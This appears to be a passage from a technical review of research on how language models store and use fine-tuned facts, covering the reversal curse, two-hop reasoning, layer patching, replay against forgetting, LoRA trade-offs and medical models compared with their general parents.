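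Difficulty therefore probably leads to long answers and errors mainly by making a model uncertain, and in weaker models the extra length then adds more errors. Some long answers have a different cause. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, often because it had found the answer but had not learned to stop, so it kept repeating that it was about to present it. A model that is confident of a wrong answer may give it briefly and in the same form every time, so the user could not detect the error from length or variation.

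## New facts that a model can recite but not reason with

A model can get a question wrong even when it can state every fact the answer depends on. Researchers often study this by teaching a model new facts, so that they know exactly how those facts appeared in training. In these experiments, models learn the new facts almost perfectly but still fail to reverse or combine them. They usually succeed when the same facts are in the prompt, so the failure comes more from how fine-tuning stores facts than from a general inability to reason.

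### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each worded in 30 ways. Some facts put the description before the name, such as "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, the largest model named the right person 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name. When the training facts put the name first, the model failed to name the person from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts stated in both orders did not help.

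The training loss partly explains this. Training on a sentence that starts with the description raises the probability of the name given the description, but the loss doesn't require the probability of the description given the name to rise as well. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. It found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0 per cent. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the problem by also training on each text backwards, with names kept intact.

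The evidence from real facts is less direct. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Berglund and colleagues asked for the celebrity only when GPT-4 had already named the parent, which guarantees some gap. Parents of celebrities are also usually more obscure than their children.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

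In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in a prompt and through fine-tuning. They used Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset and had the model choose between four names for each description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The training set included other celebrities whose names did follow their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose those names, whatever the description.

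The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. A model fine-tuned on these articles could reverse some facts. A model that learns only that "birds include eagles" might not infer that eagles are birds, but learning that eagles have wings gives it another way to reach that conclusion. Prompting still worked better on reversals and simple deductions. Both methods did poorly when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

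The researchers then put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often matched or beat prompting. This is a practical remedy, but it moves the reasoning to the stage when the extra data is generated. The tuned model benefits most if that data already includes the inference a later question needs, or one close to it.

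### What new facts do to old ones

Besides any harm to its general abilities, fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it worse at recalling what it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S base model knew the answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts and took 17 answers per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown.

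They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and its accuracy on separate test questions followed a simple formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are known and half unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones (K = 0.5, U = 0) would score about 40.6 per cent on the test. Once it has also learned the unknown facts (U = 0.5), it would score about 36.4 per cent.

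The damage was much greater when the training set contained only unknown facts. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, the model still correctly answered 95.6 per cent of the questions it had known best, but after 50 passes through the data it answered only 55.8 per cent. It scored 98.4 per cent after 50 passes through well-known facts, so the length of training alone did not cause the drop. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but partly because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts.

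One possible mechanism is that the model becomes too likely to give the new answers. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact raised the probability of its answer even in unrelated contexts. This also complicates tests of reasoning, because a model may give a newly learned answer without having worked it out.

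### Two facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models facts about invented couples, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 couples, training also included the combined question and its answer, which gave the models practice at this kind of question. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts.

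All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts. They answered the new combined questions well when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a similar result for a simplified model, which cannot go straight from A to C after learning only that A leads to B and that B leads to C.

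The model may fail because it stores the facts in the wrong layers. To answer at once, it must identify Hay in an earlier layer than the one in which it looks up Hay's birthplace. If the birthplace is stored too early, the model has already passed that layer by the time it identifies Hay. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the marriages into the first 12 or so layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into the next 12. The model still failed, so putting the facts in the right order was not enough.

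### Genes, drugs and the gap between recall and use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied the same failure with real biomedical and academic facts in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. In one example, the model learned to answer "IGFBP3" when asked which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo, and "Mecasermin" when asked which drug targets IGFBP3. It was then asked which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. To answer "Mecasermin", the model had to combine the two facts through IGFBP3, which the question doesn't mention.

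A second kind of question asked what two facts had in common. The model learned that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin and that ALB carries the drug Propiolactone. It also learned a distracting fact about a side effect of Acitretin. It then had to name a protein that carries both drugs.

Dai and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 facts at a time, using LoRA and 50 passes through the data. The table gives percentages for the biomedical facts. The "patched" columns show the effect of an intervention inside the model.

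| Model | Facts recalled | Chaining | Chaining, patched | Shared fact | Shared fact, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 | 79.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 77.4 | 95.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 87.4 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 81.5 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 79.5 | 92.1 |

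Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6 per cent of the facts but answered only 12.4 per cent of the chaining questions. On academic facts, it recalled 98.2 per cent and answered 6.8 per cent of the chaining questions. The high scores for shared facts are weaker evidence of reasoning, because "ALB" was the trained answer for each drug, so a model could answer correctly by repeating what it had learned about either drug.

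Some of the chaining questions also have more than one correct answer. An embryo expresses many genes, and IGFBP3 is only one of them. Before training, the models scored 6 per cent or less on the individual facts, which Dai and colleagues take as evidence that the facts were new. But a model that correctly named a different embryonic gene could have been marked wrong.

Chaining worked better when the model learned only the facts for a single question. With full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B recalled them after 2.5 passes on average and eventually answered 61 per cent of the chaining questions. In the runs that succeeded, the chained answer became reliable about two passes after recall did. However, the higher score may exaggerate the model's ability to chain facts, because the grading was looser in these runs and because a model that has spent 30 passes learning little except "IGFBP3" and "Mecasermin"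 may give one of those answers to almost any related question.

### Copying a fact from one layer to another

To find out whether the missing knowledge was somewhere inside the model, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching. After each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers for every token, which represents what it has computed about that token so far. Self-patching moves this representation between layers:

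1. Run the fine-tuned model on the chaining question and save the representation of the first entity, "embryo", after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at one chosen layer, replace the representation of "embryo" with the one saved from another layer.
3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual and check whether the model now answers "Mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

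Patching adds no information from outside the model, so a corrected answer suggests that the knowledge was already in the model but not where the model could use it. For Qwen2.5-7B, patching raised the share of correct chaining answers from 12.4 to 50.4 per cent.

That figure is an upper limit, because Dai and colleagues counted a question as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer. The model has 28 layers, so there are 784 pairs, and only someone who already knew the answer could tell which pair to use. As with pass@k, more attempts also mean more chances to be right by luck. If each of the 756 pairs that change anything had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer by luck, 53 per cent of questions would appear solved. Real patches are far from independent, so luck should account for much less than this, but it could still inflate the score.

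To check whether the improvement was due to luck, the researchers inserted the representation of an entity from an unrelated question, which raised accuracy only to 19.4 per cent. But they inserted it only at the layer it came from, so this control had 28 attempts per question instead of 784. A fairer test would be to choose one pair of layers using some questions and measure its success on others.

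They also compared patching with asking the model to reason in two written steps, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 39.0 per cent. They describe this as far below the patched score, but written reasoning more than tripled the accuracy without using the answer key, and users can ask for it in a prompt.

Other results better support the idea that the knowledge was present. The patches that worked followed a pattern, and the most effective ones copied a representation from an early or late layer into a middle one. Representations saved while the model was answering the simple recall question worked in much the same places as those from the chaining question (r = 0.80). In 63 per cent of the Qwen2.5-7B runs that eventually learned to chain a pair of facts, some patch already produced the answer at the moment of memorisation, when the unpatched model was right in only 5 per cent.

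### Moving facts to where the model can use them

Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores new facts in early or late layers, which is enough for recall, while multi-step reasoning depends on the middle layers. Once the model recites a fact correctly, the loss is close to zero and further training changes little, so the fact may never reach the middle layers.

Copying a late representation back to a middle layer might also help simply because the representation goes through some layers twice, which gives the model extra computation. That cannot explain why copying from early layers helped too, since those patches skip layers.

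The researchers turned their explanation into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), which adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = answer loss + λ × ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_middle and h_late are the representations of the first entity halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Training treats the late representation as fixed and moves the middle one towards it. The method doesn't need chaining questions for training or patching afterwards.

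With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two Llama models gained less than three percentage points. Recall stayed close to its earlier level. The models improved without an answer key, but even the best one still got more than four in five questions wrong. In a pilot, pulling a middle layer towards an earlier one also raised Qwen2.5-3B's score, to 15.9 per cent, so the benefit does not depend on bringing knowledge back from late layers.

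### A fact as an answer and a fact as a step

Shi (2026) argues in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that the form of a stored fact matters more than its location. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The model learns to produce the word "Japan" when asked for her citizenship. But it can name her country's head of state only if the phrase "her country" affects its middle layers the same way the name "Japan" would.

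In Shi's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning did not achieve this. Near the point where the model finishes using the phrase, its representation of the phrase was closer to the new entity (such as a country) than to the old one in only 38 per cent of questions, compared with 23 per cent before training. When Shi replaced that representation with the model's own representation of the new entity, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose to about 54 per cent, from between 21 and 28 per cent depending on the training method. Inserting the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20 per cent.

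Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, trains this directly. It moves the model's representation of "the country of citizenship of" that person towards its representation of "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". Another term keeps the citizenships of other people unchanged. The table below gives each method's percentage of correct answers on 213 questions, and the last column shows how many nearby facts the model still got right.

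| Training method | Two-step questions | Related facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 | 42 |
| Added practice questions (CaKE) | 27 | 39 |
| LRSD | 23 | 16 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 66 |

The original model answered 54 per cent of the same questions using the old facts, so facts written by LEGIBLE were easier to combine than facts learned in pretraining. LEGIBLE worked equally well when a question described the intermediate entity in a way that had not appeared in training. But changing one fact damaged about a third of the related facts the model had known.

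The result does not refute Dai and colleagues, because the two tests differ. In Shi's test, the model already knew who led Japan and had to connect one changed fact to that knowledge. In Dai and colleagues' test, the model learned both links, from embryo to IGFBP3 and from IGFBP3 to Mecasermin, during fine-tuning. A clear internal representation of IGFBP3 would help only if the model could also use it to look up the new drug fact. Shi's account does explain why Balesni and colleagues saw no improvement from placing facts in layers in the right order, because the second step still could not use what the first one produced.

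Old facts also persist in simpler tests. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models 150 invented facts and then changed the answers. During the original training, the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. After the change, they gave the new answer, but often accepted both the old and new answers when asked whether each was correct. A developer who checks only whether a model recites an updated fact could therefore miss that the old one still affects its other answers.

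Different wordings alone do not seem to solve the problem. CaKE adds practice questions written by another language model, but Shi found that its gains came entirely from questions whose answers were already in the added text. Lampinen and colleagues' much larger gains may have a similar cause, since their added text stated inferences that could appear in their tests.

### When new facts do combine

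Transfer is most likely when only one link in the chain is new. Balesni and colleagues taught models facts such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then asked who created Kevin's favourite language. The models often answered correctly without writing out the intermediate step, because they had learned who created Python in pretraining. Shi found only partial success on the same benchmark. An ordinarily fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 17 per cent, and 49 per cent with LEGIBLE, compared with 67 per cent when the question named the real entity.

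A model can combine two new facts if they appear in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues found that, without writing out their reasoning, models could then answer questions that required both facts, but did no better than chance when the facts were in separate documents. This fits the practice of teaching a model about a new drug, its gene and its uses together instead of in separate question-answer pairs.

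The model must also have practised using the second fact as a second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models handle new two-step questions reliably when the second step resembles those in training, and always fail when it does not. In the failures, the lower layers identified the intermediate entity correctly, but the upper layers had learned only to turn it into an output. Training the model to reuse the same layers for both steps improved the results substantially. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a smaller change, adding examples that map each intermediate entity to itself, made two-step questions work in artificial settings. Both findings fit Shi's view that a model must represent an entity the same way whether it is an answer or a starting point.

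Some of a model's existing facts are also easier to build on than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as the continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned a model on the labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested whether it gave the right label for others. A model that had learned the label "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

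Across 70 relations and 11 models, the best predictor of success was whether a simple linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's pre-fine-tuning representation of the place. Within each model, this measure had a correlation with success of 0.87 to 0.92, compared with only 0.63 to 0.74 for the model's ability to state the original fact. The classifier also helped predict the errors. Its top three guesses accounted for 21.5 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with 8.8 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels among places.

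The correlation is strong, but Mehri and Schütze did not test whether making a relation more readable improves transfer. Their task also resembles the classifier's, since both sort places into groups. A relation that works well in this test might still fail when the model has to combine two facts. The experiment does show that a model may state two facts equally well but reason much better with one than the other.

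### Looking facts up instead

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the new facts in the prompt instead of training them into the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared RAG with two kinds of training. They tested the models with four-option questions about events from 2024, which the models had not seen in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

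| Model | No new information | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Continued pretraining on articles about the events barely helped, while retrieval more than doubled the scores. Supervised fine-tuning did best, which seems to contradict the other studies. But Yang and colleagues used one language model to write the training questions about each short passage and another to write the test questions about the same passages. The tuned models may have learned the particular facts the test needed, or picked up on features that made the right option stand out. They also had a special output layer for choosing between options. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they could use a new fact in an unfamiliar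 question.

The comparison may also be unfair to continued pretraining. Yang and colleagues divided the articles into 1,000-token chunks but list a limit of 300 tokens for their training runs. If the limit applied here, the models never saw most of the text. Retrieval also had an advantage because each question came from a single passage of about 200 tokens, and one successful search could supply every fact needed to answer it.

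Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, removed the search step from the comparison by identifying which facts a model lacked for each question and supplying exactly those, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning. They counted an answer only if it was correct and its reasoning agreed with all the necessary facts. On questions about recent facts from Wikidata, Qwen3-1.7B scored 4.5 per cent without the missing facts, 4.8 after fine-tuning on them and 83.6 with them in its prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues similarly found that tuning for reasoning helped a model far more when a fact was in the prompt than when it was in the model's weights.

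Having the facts in the prompt was not always enough. When Feng and colleagues mixed the missing facts for 500 questions into the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell to 22.2 per cent, although GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8. A search that returns many irrelevant passages could do similar harm to a small model. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gained less than one point from having the right facts in its prompt. The much smaller Qwen model gained far more, so the prompt format may be partly responsible for Llama's result.

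No model improved much on the programming questions. Even when OpenAI's o4-mini used every supplied fact about a software library correctly, it often wrote a program that did not work. Supplying facts helps most when the model's main problem is that it lacks them, as with the Wikidata questions, and much less when it must also work out a long procedure for using them.

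## Fine-tuning on short factual answers and its effect on other tasks

Teaching a model new facts can also make it worse at unrelated tasks. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned small assistants on short factual answers and found that they became much worse at maths, programming and following instructions. Much of the decline seems to come from the models replying to almost every request with answers as short as those in their training examples.

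### What the models learned and lost

The researchers used SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-instruct, three instruction-tuned models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters each. They trained each model separately on two sets of 9,600 question-answer pairs. One set came from technical documents on energy and engineering, and the other from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models had been released. One biomedical question asked how a nanoparticle form of the drug simvastatin affected stroke damage compared with the ordinary drug.

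After one pass of full fine-tuning, each model answered 512 newly worded questions about the same facts. An answer counted as correct if at least two of three model judges found the core fact in it. The questions tested recall, so the results do not show whether the models could combine new facts.

SmolLM3's score on the biomedical questions rose from 16 to 37 per cent, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 71 to 9 per cent. It solved 33 of 64 programming problems before training and none afterwards. These losses therefore came well before the model had learned most of the facts.

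The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and subject. HumanEval+ is the programming test.

| Test | Change in score (points) | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| Math-500 | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BBH | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | – | – |

The first four tests require a written answer. For MMLU, the researchers only compared the probabilities the model gave to the four options, so the model wrote nothing.

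### A changed habit or lost knowledge

In one IFEval prompt, the model must write a letter, entirely in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote 155 words and followed the rule. After the biomedical training, it wrote a single sentence that broke the rule by starting with a capital: "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

Training on biomedical facts more likely taught the model to give short, direct answers than made it forget what lowercase letters are. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

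Short answers can also reduce accuracy by leaving out the chain of thought, and a change in style can prevent the grading program from finding a correct answer. On BBH, the program could not find an answer in 6 per cent of responses before training and 45 per cent after. Among responses where it found an answer, accuracy fell from 76 to 64 per cent, so the failures to find an answer account for much of the loss but not all of it. The decline occurred even though the BBH prompts included three worked examples.

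The stable MMLU scores suggest that the models kept most of their general knowledge. They are weaker evidence that the models can still reason, because a model could pick the right option even after losing the ability to carry out a long calculation. A stronger test would be to make a damaged model write at length again, perhaps by starting its answers for it, and see whether its accuracy returned.

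In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tuned four reasoning models on chemistry answers without the separate reasoning that the models normally write first. The models soon began to leave out the reasoning on other tasks too. In several cases, their accuracy stayed high when they still wrote it. This suggests that they could still reason well, although they may have kept writing out their reasoning mainly on easier questions. Excluding the missing reasoning from the loss, so that training no longer rewarded the models for skipping it, preserved much of their tendency to write it.

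### What answer length can explain

Shi and colleagues compared 60 tuned models, produced by ten training methods. Models that kept more of their original answer length usually kept more of their accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.77 on IFEval, 0.81 on Math-500 and 0.84 on BBH.

The correlation does not prove that shorter answers caused the errors. A training method that changes a model less will tend to preserve both the length and the accuracy of its answers, even if neither affects the other. Most of the IFEval failures also involved rules unrelated to length. The pass rate fell by 11 points for rules about length, but from 90 to 13 per cent for rules about opening or closing phrases.

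The tuned models failed more often when their answers were much shorter or much longer than the original model's. On IFEval prompts that the original model had handled correctly, they failed 20 per cent of the time when their answers were close to the original length, 70 per cent when their answers were less than a quarter as long, and 49 per cent when their answers were more than a quarter longer.

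Comparing the two subjects gives a rough test of whether short answers cause the damage. The biomedical answers averaged about 22 tokens and the engineering answers about 37. Biomedical training damaged SmolLM3 and Phi-4-mini more than engineering training did, but the two damaged Qwen3 about equally. The subjects also differ in other ways, so a proper test would teach the same facts to two copies of a model, using short answers for one and long answers for the other.

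### Replaying the model's own answers

Shi and colleagues' remedy is a form of replay, which means mixing material that represents a model's earlier behaviour into its new training. Before teaching the facts, they had each model answer 9,600 general instructions, split equally between instruction following, academic questions, maths, programming and translation. They saved the answers without checking whether they were right. Each training step then used equal numbers of factual examples and saved answers, with the loss

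L = L_facts + 0.25 × L_replay

L_facts is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the new answers. L_replay is the average, over the tokens of the saved answers, of

Σ p₀(v) × log [p₀(v) / p(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, p₀ is the original model's probability for it and p is the probability from the model in training. This sum is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and it is zero when they are identical. Suppose the original model gave "dear" a probability of 0.9 as the first word of a letter and "Please" 0.1. If training on facts reversed these, the divergence would be 1.76, and the replay term would push the probabilities back. The model would remain free to change its answers to biomedical questions.

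The average decline across the five tests, counting any gain as zero, shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models still learned the new facts, gaining 15.5 points on average, compared with 15.2 under ordinary fine-tuning. SmolLM3 answered the voting prompt with a 195-word letter in lowercase.

The researchers then varied the text used for replay and the form of the loss.

| Text used to preserve behaviour | Loss on that text | IFEval change | Average decline | Gain on new facts |
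|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Training answers about the new facts | KL | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text the model generated without a prompt | KL | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| A dataset's answers to the general instructions | Next-token | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The model's own answers to those instructions | Next-token | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The model's own answers to those instructions | KL | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

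The last two rows have similar results, so the choice of text mattered much more than the form of the loss. The unprompted text had exactly as many tokens as the model's own answers, which makes that comparison fair. The answers about new facts had only about a tenth as many, which may partly explain their poor result.

Replaying the dataset's answers led to more forgetting than replaying the model's own in five of the six settings. Models that replayed the dataset's answers wrote Math-500 solutions of the original length but still lost 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the full method. This is further evidence that length does not fully explain the forgetting.

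The use of unprompted text follows Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant a language for designing computer chips, and found that replaying unprompted text almost eliminated forgetting. But in that experiment they measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests, which may have missed the kind of damage that Shi and colleagues found in written answers. They also found that, even with replay, very small models trained on huge amounts of text had too little spare capacity to learn new material without losing some of the old.

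A model's own answers may also need to be reasonably good for replaying them to work well. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that replaying a model's low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay. Developers already use the technique. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting the open model Nemotron 3 Super by mixing in both the model's own outputs and some of its original training data.

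Shi and colleagues tested largely the same skills that the replayed instructions cover, so replay may protect other abilities less well. They did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests or handled long documents.

### Whether LoRA forgets less

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, LoRA hurt performance on other tasks less than full fine-tuning did, but the model also learned less. The average decline was 13.7 points, about half that of full fine-tuning, and the gain on new facts was 5.1 points, about a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same number of updates, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it often needs longer training.

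Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found a similar trade-off when they trained Llama-2-7B on programming and maths. After tuning on programming questions, the fully tuned model averaged 41 per cent on three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, and a LoRA version averaged 51 per cent. LoRA learned less programming than full fine-tuning when it used the usual small number of added weights, but with many more (rank 256) it matched full fine-tuning and still forgot less. In maths, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting.

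Multiple-choice scores fell in Biderman and colleagues' study but hardly changed in Shi and colleagues'. Biderman and colleagues trained on far more text, with up to 16 passes through 73 million tokens of programming examples. Longer training may therefore erode knowledge that a short run leaves intact. If so, a change in how the model answers would explain less of the loss.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but that it could forget more at high learning rates. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, on a 205-million-parameter model, LoRA both learned less and forgot more.

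### On-policy training and learning rates

In on-policy training, such as most reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just written. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's other abilities than supervised fine-tuning did when both methods reached similar performance on the new task.

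The researchers found that forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured on the new task. A simple curve explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, so the benefit did not depend on penalising wrong answers. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose correct labels that kept the model as close as possible to its original predictions.

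However, reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts that the model would never generate on its own. Self-distillation fine-tuning avoids this problem. The model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that is given the correct answer supplies the target probabilities for each token. When Shi and colleagues tried this method, performance on other tasks fell by an average of 14.2 points, while accuracy on the new facts rose by 8.5 points. The models' IFEval answers still shrank to about a third of their original length, perhaps because the copy was given a short factual answer.

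Training a model on its own answers is not enough to prevent forgetting if those answers cover only the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found severe forgetting after training on answers that the initial model had generated once, and less when the researchers generated fresh answers before each training pass. Shi and colleagues also generated their replay answers only once, but these answered general instructions, so they directly covered the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep.

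Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that poor training settings explain much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 examples, its average on six other tests fell from 65.0 to 54.3 per cent. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, the average fell only to 63.5, though the tool-use score was one point lower. Self-distillation averaged 64.4, so its advantage shrank to 0.9 points. On bar exam questions, however, the best balance they found for supervised fine-tuning still lowered scores on other tests by 9.9 points, compared with 5.4 for self-distillation.

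A high learning rate probably does not fully explain Shi and colleagues' results, because they already used a rate of 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, with batches of 32. A lower rate might still have helped their smaller models. Joshi and colleagues saw the same contrast between kinds of test. At their highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required written answers and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options.

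Larger models can also forget, as Joshi and colleagues found when they repeated their experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model. But they did not train that model on short factual answers, and Shi and colleagues tested no model above about 4 billion parameters. It is unclear how much a larger model would forget after such training, or whether a small model would forget less if it learned the same facts from full explanations.

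## Medical and astronomy models against the general models they came from

Developers of specialist models usually train on far more text than Shi and colleagues used in *InstructReplay*. They continue a general model's pretraining on text from one field, then often fine-tune it on questions from that field. To show that this extra training helped, the specialist model must outscore its parent, the general model it came from, on the same questions. In comparisons with a parent or a closely related model, specialist training has often improved recall of the field's facts, but it has helped much less reliably with harder tasks, such as interpreting a patient's notes or solving an astronomy problem.

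### Ten medical models and their parents

By 2024, developers were regularly turning new open models into medical ones, mostly by training them on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these medical models, from seven families and with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the general models they were built from. The developers of three families had published no such comparison, and none of the seven families' developers had checked whether the differences they saw could be due to chance.

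Some test questions resembled medical exam questions, and others were about clinical notes, such as whether a patient had diabetes or what an abbreviation meant in context. For each model, the researchers tried 11 prompt formats with ten sets of three worked examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions. For tests without examples, they chose only among the 11 formats.

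They used the bootstrap to allow for chance. They drew questions at random from the test, with repeats, until they had a new test of the same size, then calculated the difference in accuracy between the medical model and its parent. After repeating this 10,000 times, they counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95 per cent of the differences lay on one side of zero. The table gives the medical models' results as percentages of all comparisons.

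| Test | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions, no examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Exam-style questions, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Exam-style questions, after fine-tuning | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The worst result, on clinical notes with three examples in the prompt, comes from only 30 comparisons (8 wins, 5 ties and 17 losses). Many notes were too long to fit several in one prompt, so these comparisons cover three datasets of short extracts, two of them about abbreviations.

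Many of the medical models' losses seem to have more to do with the form of their answers than with their medical knowledge. When the researchers forced the models to choose one of the answer letters, the share of comparisons the medical models lost on exam-style questions with three examples fell from 38.2 to 14.6 per cent. On clinical notes it fell from 56.7 to 43.3 per cent. BioMedGPT-LM-7B had lost all its comparisons on clinical notes without examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant, but it won half of them when restricted to the answer letters. Wins on exam-style questions with three examples did not increase, however, so poor formatting had not been hiding much extra medical knowledge.

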